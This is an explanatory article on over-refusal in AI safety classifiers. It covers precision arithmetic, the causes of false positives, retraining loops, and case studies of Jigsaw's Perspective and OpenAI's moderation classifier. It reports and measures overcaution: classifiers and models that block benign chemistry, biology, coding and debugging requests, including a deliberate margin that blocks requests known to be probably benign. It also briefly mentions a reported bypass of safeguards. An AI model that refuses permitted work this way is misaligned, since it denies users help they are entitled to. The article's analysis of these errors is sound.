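# Over-refusal in safety classifiers: retraining on harmless categories that an earlier version blocked

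## Why safety classifiers block harmless requests, and how retraining is meant to help

A safety classifier is a model that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI system or online platform and blocks whatever looks harmful. It is separate from the model that writes the answers, which is called the guarded model. AI companies use these classifiers to help prevent serious misuse, such as requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and social platforms use them to block abuse. The classifiers also block harmless material, such as a student's chemistry homework or a programmer's request to fix a bug. Blocking a request that the system's own policy allows is called an over-refusal.

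One remedy is to find the harmless categories that the current version wrongly blocks, add examples of them to the training data, retrain the classifier, check it again, and repeat. Whether this helps depends on why the classifier made its errors. The results also need careful interpretation, because several different changes can lower the number of blocked requests.

### Before, during or after the answer

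A classifier scores a prompt, an answer, or the two together, and the score estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a system with two classifiers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier scores the answer again at every token (a word or piece of a word) while the model is still writing, and the system stops the answer as soon as one score passes the threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and the growing answer together.

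Checks can also run after a model has answered. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among the safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5, along with access controls and the model's own safety training. This monitoring can reveal patterns of misuse, but it happens too late to stop the user from reading an answer.

Where and how often classifiers are applied has some effect on false alarms. If either of two classifiers can block a conversation, their false alarms add up, minus any overlap. A classifier that scores every token has hundreds of chances to make a mistake in one long answer. Cunningham and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on scores averaged over neighbouring tokens, so that one stray high score would not block a whole conversation.

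The guarded model refuses requests too, and a user may not be able to tell whether the model or the classifier refused. Programmers can tell because, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal arrives with a machine-readable marker and a policy category such as "cyber", while the model's own refusal is ordinary text. The classifier's refusal also counts as a successful response, so a developer who checks only for errors will miss it. Some systems use a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's own apps rerouted flagged prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Programmers who used the model through its API got a plain refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

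Retraining the classifier doesn't reduce the guarded model's own refusals, which can be a large part of the total. Sharma and colleagues tested 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The guarded model refused 3.6% of them on its own and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, so even a perfect classifier would have left about half of the refusals in place.

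### Counting the errors

A classifier can flag a harmful request (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN), and it can flag a harmless request (a false positive, FP) or let it through (a true negative, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts. For example, a classifier might screen a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and catch 95% of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

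| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate: share of harmless items flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | about 1,000 / 999,900 = 0.1% |
| Miss rate: share of harmful items let through | FN / (FN + TP) | 5 / 100 = 5% |
| Flag rate: share of all traffic flagged | (TP + FP) / all items | about 1,095 / 1,000,000 = 0.11% |
| Precision: share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | about 95 / 1,095 = 9% |

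When nearly all conversations are harmless, even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose 100 out of about a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of them. If it also flags one in a thousand harmless conversations, it makes about 1,000 wrong flags, so about ten out of eleven flags are wrong. Halving the false-positive rate cuts the wrong flags to about 500 but raises precision, the share of flags that are correct, only from 8.7% to about 16%. For half of all flags to be right, the rate would have to drop to roughly one in 10,500. Catching more harm makes almost no difference, since catching all 100 harmful conversations at the original false-positive rate would raise precision only to 9.1%.

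Written out in general, with *b* for the share of traffic that is harmful, *c* for the share of harm that the classifier catches and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. People tend to overlook this, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the same formula to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what such a system can do, and he worried that security officers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.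 When a safety classifier blocks requests automatically, no officer can ignore a false alarm, so a wrong flag directly affects the person whose request it stopped.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to apply precision figures from test sets to live traffic. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports 99.74% precision for a trained safety classifier on a test with 397 violations and 238 harmless items. The classifier caught 98.5% of the violations and wrongly flagged one harmless item, or 0.42%. If both rates held on traffic with one harmful conversation in 10,000, precision would fall to about 2%, only because harmful items would be much rarer. One error in 238 is too few to estimate the false-positive rate with any confidence.

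Developers often publish the flag rate because they can compute it without deciding which flags were right. When harmful requests are rare, this rate is close to the false-positive rate, as the 0.11% and 0.1% in the example show. But it is an average over all users, so it can hide large differences between, say, a chemist and a novelist. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, about a ninth of the 3.4% that the same classifiers added on chemistry queries.

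### Where the false positives come from

Some words appear mostly in harmful training data. Suppose that the word "toxin" occurs in 1,000 training examples, 900 of them harmful. A classifier trained on them learns to treat the word alone as strong evidence of harm, which makes it more likely to flag a question about food poisoning that mentions toxins. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the standard example of a request to "kill" a computer process. Harmless requests that share words or form with harmful ones are called harmless look-alikes. The paper's own classifier wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set built from such look-alikes.

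*COGNIT-Guard* shows how strongly sensitive keywords can affect harm scores. A language model with no training for the task kept giving scores above 0.88 as long as the keywords stayed in the prompt, even when the rest of the wording showed that the enquiry was innocent. The trained classifier scored such enquiries at 0.003 and attacks at 0.992. With suitable training, a classifier can therefore learn not to treat a request as harmful just because it contains those keywords.

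Models that answer requests seem to have much the same statistical problem as separate safety classifiers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced over-refusal in these models to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. A harmful request may include a phrase like "create a video" or an ordinary way of asking for help, and safety training teaches the model to associate those phrases with refusal, along with the harmful part.

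A second cause is a gap in the harmless data. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a public summary of the work by Sharma and colleagues, contrasts mustard, whose recipes the classifier should pass, with mustard gas, whose recipes it should block. If the harmful training examples include plenty about chemical weapons but the harmless ones are only small talk and cookery, nothing in the data distinguishes dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry, and a classifier could flag the whole subject without making any training errors. The starting model can also introduce bias. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers when they started from a model without prior safety training. They suspected that safety training had already trained the other models to treat a broader range of content as harmful, such as all talk of explosives, when the classifier's task covered only chemical weapons.

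Other false positives are deliberate. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, a help page for its model-testing web tool, says that the company's moderation accepts some false positives to catch more harmful content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which classifiers block requests the company knows are probably benign and allow only those that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and security researchers noticed immediately. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who complained that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", and cited another researcher who triggered the safeguards just by asking for secure code.

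Classifiers may also block harmless requests because the policy they enforce is broad. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters for a narrow category, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5, by contrast, launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. A dual-use request is one whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The Fable 5 classifiers are meant to block high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing, where a company hires someone to attack its own systems. A classifier that refuses a professional tester's legitimate request is therefore applying the policy correctly. A refusal to debug ordinary code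 is a false positive, because debugging is on the benign list.

The low-risk group is less clear-cut. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass but says it still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. It counts benign requests blocked in the margin as false positives, even though it blocks them on purpose. That seems right, because a deliberate block still denies the user help with a harmless request.

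### The retraining loop, step by step

Retraining targets the first two causes. If the developer adds 900 harmless examples containing "toxin" to the thousand above, the share of "toxin" examples that are harmful falls from 90% to about 47%. The word alone is then almost useless for predicting harm, so the classifier has to use something else to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, such as whether the request asks how to produce the substance.

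1. The developer collects flagged requests, either from live traffic or by running the classifier on a set of requests believed to be harmless. Complaints help too. OpenAI's help page asks users to click a thumbs-down beside a mistaken warning.
2. Reviewers judge each flag against the written policy. Human reviewers, other models or a mixture can do this, and every later step inherits their mistakes. A harmful request that they wave through as harmless becomes a training example that teaches the classifier to miss.
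3. They group the wrong flags into categories. A single blocked question about bleach yields one training example, whereas "explaining the properties of household chemicals" yields as many as the developer cares to produce. In Anthropic's systems the categories go into a constitution, a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content from which a language model generates the training examples.
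4. The developer writes, generates or gathers harmless examples for each category. Variety matters here. Anthropic translated its generated examples into other languages and rewrote them in different styles, including the styles of known attacks, so that the classifier would not come to treat an unusual form as a sign of harm.
5. The classifier trains again, on the new examples together with the old ones. The harmful examples have to stay in, or the balance tips the other way.
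6. The developer resets the threshold. A score of 0.8 from the new version need not mean what 0.8 meant before.
7. The new version goes through tests for new misses and for new false positives, including false positives in categories that nobody was trying to fix. A shadow deployment can supply part of the answer: the classifier runs on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran one for a month and measured a flag rate of 0.05%.

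The sixth step is easy to neglect. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) covers a related case, in which the developer updates the underlying model but leaves the classifier and its threshold unchanged. The paper counts the classifier as damaged if its false-positive rate at the old threshold at least doubles or falls by at least half. Users would notice only an improvement if the rate fell, but a sudden drop in false positives may mean that the classifier has also begun to let harmful content through.

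Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks while false positives stayed under fixed limits. One limit was an increase of at most half a percentage point on WildChat conversations with several turns. If a developer resets the threshold to the same false-positive limit after each round of retraining, better harmless data will lead to more attacks caught, with false positives staying about the same. To reduce over-refusals instead, the developer has to hold the share of attacks caught steady.

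Reviewing live traffic also gives a steady supply of evidence for relaxing the classifier but hardly any for tightening it. In the example with a million conversations, a reviewer who reads the 1,095 flagged ones will find many false positives. The five misses are among the 998,905 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would most likely contain none of them. Evidence of misses has to come mainly from people the developer pays to attack the system and from collections of earlier attacks.

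Retraining can also increase over-refusal. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic conceded that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. The next round of the retraining loop then has to correct these false positives. Sharma and colleagues had already reported, based on preliminary experiments, that the loop could reduce false positives.

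### Three changes that lower the flag rate

When a developer announces that its classifier now blocks far fewer requests, at least three things may have happened, alone or together.

The developer may have raised the threshold. This can only remove flags, both correct and incorrect, and doesn't make the classifier any better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. In the running example, a higher threshold might remove 500 of the 1,000 false positives but let another ten harmful conversations through. Whether that is an improvement depends on what those ten conversations contain.

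The classifier may instead get better at separating harmful items from harmless ones. Harmful items then score higher relative to harmless ones, and false positives and misses can both fall. On the test in *COGNIT-Guard*, the trained classifier wrongly flagged 0.42% of harmless items, compared with 35.71% for the untrained model, and its misses fell from 15.37% to 1.51%. Moving one classifier's threshold could not have reduced both. Training on new harmless examples can improve separation, and so can using a larger classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the questions in a graduate-level chemistry test, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. Among classifiers that gave the same level of protection against attacks, the larger ones generally made fewer such errors. Some harmless requests are hard for a small model to interpret correctly, and training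 on more examples may not fix that.

The AUROC, a common summary of separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports it separately from the error rates at the threshold because moving the threshold doesn't change it. For a deployed classifier, the AUROC is a rough guide at best, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would block a tenth of all traffic. The catch rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate is more informative.

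Published comparisons mix thresholds and separation freely. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 safety classifiers and found very different balances between the two errors. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models flagged harmless material at much higher rates than they missed harmful material, while PolyGuard-8B, on prompts, missed 9.58% of the harmful ones and flagged 9.11% of the harmless ones. From the false-positive rates alone one could not say which classifier is better, since a poor balance may only reflect a low threshold. (A false-positive rate of 9% on ordinary traffic would mean some 90,000 wrong flags in the million conversations above.)

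The third possibility is a narrower policy, which changes what counts as an error. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations touch on biology and the policy blocks the whole subject. A classifier that flags all 20,000 has made no false positives under that policy. If the developer then restricts the policy to weapons, and only 20 of those conversations concern weapons, 19,980 of the same flags become false positives, even though the classifier's scores haven't changed. Retraining to the new policy removes most of them, and the flag rate falls sharply. Users are better off, but the drop comes at least as much from the decision to allow more as from any gain in the classifier's accuracy.

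Telling whether false positives fell because of a moved threshold, better separation or a changed policy requires the miss rate before and after, measured on the same harmful test items under the same policy. If false positives fell and misses rose, the threshold probably moved. If both fell, separation improved. If the list of forbidden content changed, the two false-positive rates measure different things, and comparing them requires relabeling the old version's decisions. Developers seldom publish all of this. For instance, Anthropic's account of its biology classifier says that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% after the constitution was rewritten and the classifier retrained, but gives no miss rate for either version.

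## A toxicity classifier that flagged the names of identity groups (2018)

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, made an early and unusually well-documented attempt to remove false positives by retraining. It built Perspective, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. The classifier scored what people wrote to one another rather than guarding a model, and each website decided what to do with the score. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021 and lists the New York Times among its users.

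Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and their colleagues at Jigsaw set out to explain and lower these scores in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). They used a small neural network and 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion.

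The harm from a false positive depended on how a website used the scores. If a site deleted every comment that scored above a threshold, its users would struggle to discuss any topic that called for the word "gay". Dixon and colleagues pointed out that if a site used the scores to decide which comments moderators read first, harmless comments containing the word might even appear sooner than others.

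### Why "gay" raised the score

The researchers manually compiled a list of 51 common identity terms and compared how often each one appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. About 9.6% of comments in their general test sample were toxic. Combining that figure with the published frequencies gives a rough estimate of what share of the comments containing each term were toxic.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the term that were toxic |
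|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

On this data, a classifier that labelled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would have been right about most of them, even if the raters had made no mistakes. By the same arithmetic, only about 270 of the 127,820 comments seem to have used the word harmlessly. The network could take context into account, but training on so few harmless examples did little to teach it the difference.

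### Adding harmless passages

For the terms with the worst imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text until examples containing each term were toxic at the same rate as the dataset overall. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths. Toxic comments tend to be short, and the network was sensitive to length, so if all the new text had been long, the classifier could have kept treating short comments with "gay" as toxic.

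The original problem was a scarcity of harmless comments containing these words, so the researchers added passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They labelled 1,000 of them to test this assumption, and 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 passages in all, equal to 3.6% of the original training set. Based on the rounded frequencies above, about 640 of the original comments contained "gay", and some 370 of those were toxic. Reducing the toxic share to 9.6% would have required about 3,800 examples containing the word, so balancing "gay" alone would have required about 3,200 added passages.

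Any extra data might improve a classifier, so the researchers also trained a control version with 4,620 passages picked at random from Wikipedia articles. They trained the original, the control and the targeted version ten times each, because results vary between training runs.

### Before and after

To test for bias, the team put identity terms into sentence templates and produced 77,000 examples, half harmless ("I am ...") and half toxic ("I hate all ..."). The wording around each term was the same, so differences between terms had to come from the terms themselves. For each classifier, they set the threshold where the false-positive rate and the miss rate on ordinary comments were equal. They then added up how far the false-positive rate for each term, FPR*ₜ*, lay from the rate for the whole templated set, FPR:

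false-positive equality difference = Σ*ₜ* |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

They calculated the same sum for misses. They also reported the AUROC, as a measure of separation.

| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Targeted passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in false-positive rate, summed | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences in miss rate, summed | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUROC, templated sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
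| AUROC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

Adding the targeted passages cut the differences in false-positive rates by 29%, while adding the random ones raised them by 5%. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the passages' content, not just from having more data. The targeted passages barely reduced accuracy on ordinary comments.

The sums are hard to interpret. No single difference can exceed 1, and there were only about 50 terms, so a total of 74 presumably pools all ten training runs. If so, the false-positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the change and about 11 points after it, which is still a large gap.

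The sum also measures only how much the false positive rate varied between terms, so a classifier that wrongly flagged half of the harmless sentences for every term would get a perfect score of zero. The AUROC on templated sentences is better evidence that the classifier had learned to separate harmless sentences from toxic ones, but it rose only from 0.952 to 0.960.

Pinned AUC, another measure in the paper, also improved. It is the AUROC on a mixture of comments containing one term and an equal number of comments from the whole dataset. The same team's *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) showed that this measure is unreliable when some groups have a larger share of toxic comments than others. The templates largely avoid this problem because they use the same sentences for every term, but the problem remains for real comments.

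### What the method needs

As in the earlier "toxin" example, the added text makes the word alone useless for predicting the label, so the classifier has to learn from the words around it. This is the main reason to expect the method to work for other kinds of over-refusal.

The method depends on knowing which terms the classifier wrongly associates with toxicity. People had to think of the 51 terms, and any term they missed would keep whatever association it had. Dixon and colleagues hoped to automate this step. They also saw a difficulty with words such as "white" and "black", which have many uses. A passage about a black car adds a harmless example of the word without teaching the classifier anything about how people discuss race.

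The developer also needs a lot of text that can safely be assumed harmless. Encyclopedia articles worked for the names of identity groups, but they would be riskier for a classifier that screens for weapons, since an article about nerve agents might contain information the classifier should block. More recently, developers have often used language models to write harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

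Even for identity terms, encyclopedia articles were an imperfect match for conversation. They rarely contain sentences like "I am a gay man," so the classifier may have learned partly that "gay" is harmless in formal prose while still treating it as a sign of toxicity in conversation. That could be one reason so much of the gap remained.

### From templates to real comments

Jigsaw used the method in Perspective itself. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compared the service's first toxicity model with the latest one, which Jigsaw had retrained in this way. One measure was the probability that a toxic example that doesn't mention a group scores higher than a harmless one that does. On templated sentences, this probability rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67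 to 0.98 for "lesbian". The 0.43 means that, more often than not, the original model gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without the word.

The words still raised the scores in the new model. Another measure, which compares harmless sentences only with each other, implies that a sentence containing "gay" scored higher than one without it about 98% of the time in the old model and 97% in the new one. The new model raised the scores by less, so fewer harmless sentences scored above toxic ones, but a website with a low threshold could still have flagged many of them.

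Borkan and colleagues also assembled 1.8 million real comments from online forums and had people label 450,000 of them by the identities they mentioned. About 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. The new model did better for most groups on comments of under 100 characters, but its results changed much less across comments of all lengths.

This comparison had no random control, and the two models may have differed in other ways. But the gains appeared where Jigsaw had added data. Most of the harmless examples it added were short comments, where the imbalance was greatest. It added none for some groups, including black and Asian people, and the results for those groups did not improve even in short comments. The retraining seems to have fixed mainly the cases it targeted.

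### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

A list of words can't capture every kind of harmless comment. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) looked for other kinds by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems catch people who quote abuse to object to it, a form of counter-speech. The researchers turned such complaints into 3,728 short test cases, each checked by five annotators, and ran them through Perspective in December 2020, using its score for attacks on identity with a threshold of 50%.

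| Kind of harmless sentence | Share that Perspective wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Swearing without hate | 2.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group ("I live with two ...") | 15.9% |
| Praise for a group ("I love immigrants") | 46.0% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | 71.6% |
| Objection that refers to hate speech | 81.6% |
| Objection that quotes hate speech | 84.4% |
| Hateful statement negated ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 96.2% |

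These sentences are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often Perspective made mistakes on ordinary comments. The rates were also very uneven. Perspective did well on neutral mentions, the kind of sentence that Jigsaw had worked on, whereas two research models that Röttger and colleagues trained on public datasets wrongly flagged 79% and 41% of them. HateCheck has no results for Perspective from before the retraining, so it doesn't show how much of this advantage came from the added passages.

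The harder categories need different training examples. Encyclopedia passages containing the word "gay" don't teach a classifier how to treat a comment that calls a hateful statement hurtful, which can repeat the whole statement. Röttger and colleagues thought that more examples of counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and negated hate would probably help, but warned that adding them could introduce new biases.

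### The end of Perspective, and its successors

Perspective's errors on identity terms are now mostly of historical interest because the service is being shut down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day and says advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw is not directly helping websites move to a replacement.

Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective and four other commercial services in 2024, partly with the templates from 2018. They replaced the name of a minority with that of a majority group and compared the scores. Naming a minority generally raised the score, most consistently for LGBTQIA+ people. The researchers also sorted a sample of false positives by cause. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of the causes for Perspective, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. Perspective's most common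 cause was slurs, at 23%.

Its low false-positive rates came with a high miss rate on ToxiGen, a test set of mostly implicit, machine-written hate. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless items but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its AUROC was 0.829, so it separated the two much better than its miss rate suggests, and a lower threshold would have caught more hate.

Large language models do far better on HateCheck. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave the test to four current models in September 2026. Averaged over hateful and harmless cases, their accuracy was between 95% and 97%. Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared in comparisons of identical sentences. The remaining group differences were mainly in misses, as two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups. One of the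 models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 16% of the objections that quote hate speech, compared with Perspective's 84%. HateCheck has been public for years, so some of the improvement may come from models having seen it in training.

Smaller models can still flag a lot of harmless text. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two openly available general-purpose models, flagged a harmless sentence in which the writer disclosed something personal. Llama flagged 85% of all harmless items across seven test sets. Dedicated safety classifiers flagged fewer harmless items, but several missed more harmful content.

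Reclaimed slurs remain difficult even for systems that platforms are considering as replacements for Perspective. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. Their overall scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a safety classifier designed for conversations with AI models, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the annotators assumed that each author belonged to the group, which the text of a post often doesn't reveal.

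Chance and Chang also tried changing the written policy instead of retraining. They added a line to the instructions for ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its average harm score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much as with a higher threshold, ShieldGemma classified more of the reclaimed uses correctly, but Chance and Chang found that it was no better at distinguishing them from abuse.

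## OpenAI's moderation classifier: choosing live traffic to label and retrain on

OpenAI used its moderation classifier's scores on live traffic to choose which texts people should label next, whereas Jigsaw's researchers had to guess which words their classifier handled badly. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its Moderation API, a service developers use to check text for harmful content.

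The classifier is a small language model that gives each text eight scores. Five cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three cover the most severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. The category definitions list content that annotators should treat as harmless, including sex education, neutral mentions of a group, and hate speech quoted to comment on it.

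### Finding rare examples

Most kinds of harmful content were rare in OpenAI's traffic. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%, so labelling 10,000 random prompts would turn up about four examples of self-harm and two threats. Annotators would spend nearly all their time on ordinary harmless text. OpenAI used a repeating cycle to find more useful examples:

1. It draws a large random sample of live traffic, masks personal information and scores every text with the current classifier.
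2. It selects texts in three ways. Some come at random from the whole sample, some at random from the texts that score above a threshold, and some from those that score closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. It pools these texts and adjusts the mix, weighting each group by the square root of its size. If one group has 10,000 texts and another has 100, the larger group gets ten times as many places instead of a hundred times as many.
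4. Annotators label the selected texts, OpenAI retrains the classifier on them, and the cycle starts again.

Choosing which live traffic to label and retrain on is called active learning. To measure its effect, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds of retraining twice, first with active selection and then with random selection. In each round they scored 500,000 live texts and chose about 2,000 to label.

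| Label | Random selection | Active selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% | – |

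For hateful threats, labeling 2,000 items would yield about 13 examples with active selection and fewer than one with random selection. The classifier trained on actively selected data also improved more in every category, and up to ten times as much in rare ones. The measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, the share of harmful items caught. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of harmful items in the test.

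Both versions used the same number of labels, so the gain came from choosing better texts. The experiment tested the three kinds of selection only as a mixture, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What this selection does to false positives

OpenAI designed the selection to find harmful content, but it also finds false positives. About 60% of the actively selected texts were harmless. Some came from the random share. The others had scored high or close to 0.5, so the classifier had flagged or nearly flagged them. Labelling these texts harmless and retraining on them serves the same purpose as Jigsaw's Wikipedia passages, but nobody has to guess which words cause false positives. The texts also come from real users, so they match the style of the traffic the classifier screens.

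Coverage is uneven, however. A harmless category that accounts for one in 500 high-scoring texts would get about two of every thousand labels in that group, probably too few to change how the classifier treats it. The square-root weighting helps only if the groups happen to separate such texts from the rest. If customers opt out of sharing their data, false positives that occur only in their users' texts are never labeled or used for retraining.

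Which texts are wrongly blocked also depends on the customer's threshold. A website that blocks everything above 0.2 will wrongly block some texts that score 0.3. Those scores are far from 0.5 and probably too low for the high-score selection, so only the random share is likely to include these texts.

Harmful texts with low scores are almost as hard to find this way as by reviewing only flagged traffic. If a third of the 2,000 labels went to random texts, a hateful threat would appear among those texts in only about one round out of five.

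Markov and colleagues don't report false-positive rates. A higher AUPRC means fewer wrong flags, on average, for the same share of harm caught, but it doesn't show which harmless texts are flagged less often. A developer also can't calculate the false-positive rate from the selected texts without first correcting for how the system chose them.

### Checking the labels

An annotator who marks a harmless text as harmful teaches the classifier to over-refuse. To reduce such mistakes, OpenAI held regular sessions on borderline cases and on texts where annotators and its own auditors disagreed, then made the instructions more specific.

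The company found that simple agreement between annotators and auditors was a poor measure of quality. If one text in a thousand is harmful, an annotator who marks everything harmless will agree with a perfect auditor 99.9% of the time. OpenAI therefore checked ten texts per category that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The first ten can expose harmless texts with a harmful label, and the other ten can expose harm that annotators overlooked. The auditors combined the results into an F1 score, a single figure that is high only when both precision and the catch rate are high:

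F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The team also split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors checked a random portion of the texts where the score and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the labels they checked were wrong, annotators relabelled all the texts where the two disagreed. This can catch scattered mistakes, but if annotators consistently mislabel some kind of harmless text, both classifiers will learn the same mistake and agree with the labels.

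Some disagreements over labels are not mistakes. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that a majority vote among annotators can override the views of marginalised groups. For example, a majority that doesn't recognise when a slur has been reclaimed could label harmless uses of it as harmful, and the audit would count these false positives as correct.

### When one phrase is enough

An early version of the classifier labelled "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Another version labelled "all immigrants." as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. Those examples came from HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues built to test classifiers for this kind of error.

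To find such phrases, the researchers removed pieces from training texts until the score fell below 0.8. On average, they could cut a text from 722 characters to 16 before that happened. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The others showed that punctuation could raise the score and that the classifier had memorised some of its training examples.

The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a harmless text can contain an unsafe fragment. In one HateCheck example, the writer warns that threatening to kill immigrants will land you in jail. A classifier that relied on the threat alone would wrongly flag this sentence, even though the fragment was unsafe.

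People trying to make the classifier fail found more errors. The "#" symbol raised the hate score, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. Words that can refer to race also raised the score in harmless sentences such as "I hate black cats!"

OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a "black blanket", which made it harmless. Jigsaw had added only harmless text, while OpenAI's matched examples also show the classifier that neither an insult nor a group's name is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

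Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. Markov and colleagues did not train a control model with the same amount of other data, so some of the gain may have come from the extra volume. Volume alone probably does not explain all of it, because performance fell in another test when they added twice as many machine-written examples, with assumed labels, as there were existing training examples. Some bias also remained despite the templates, as "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score.

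### Why public datasets were not enough

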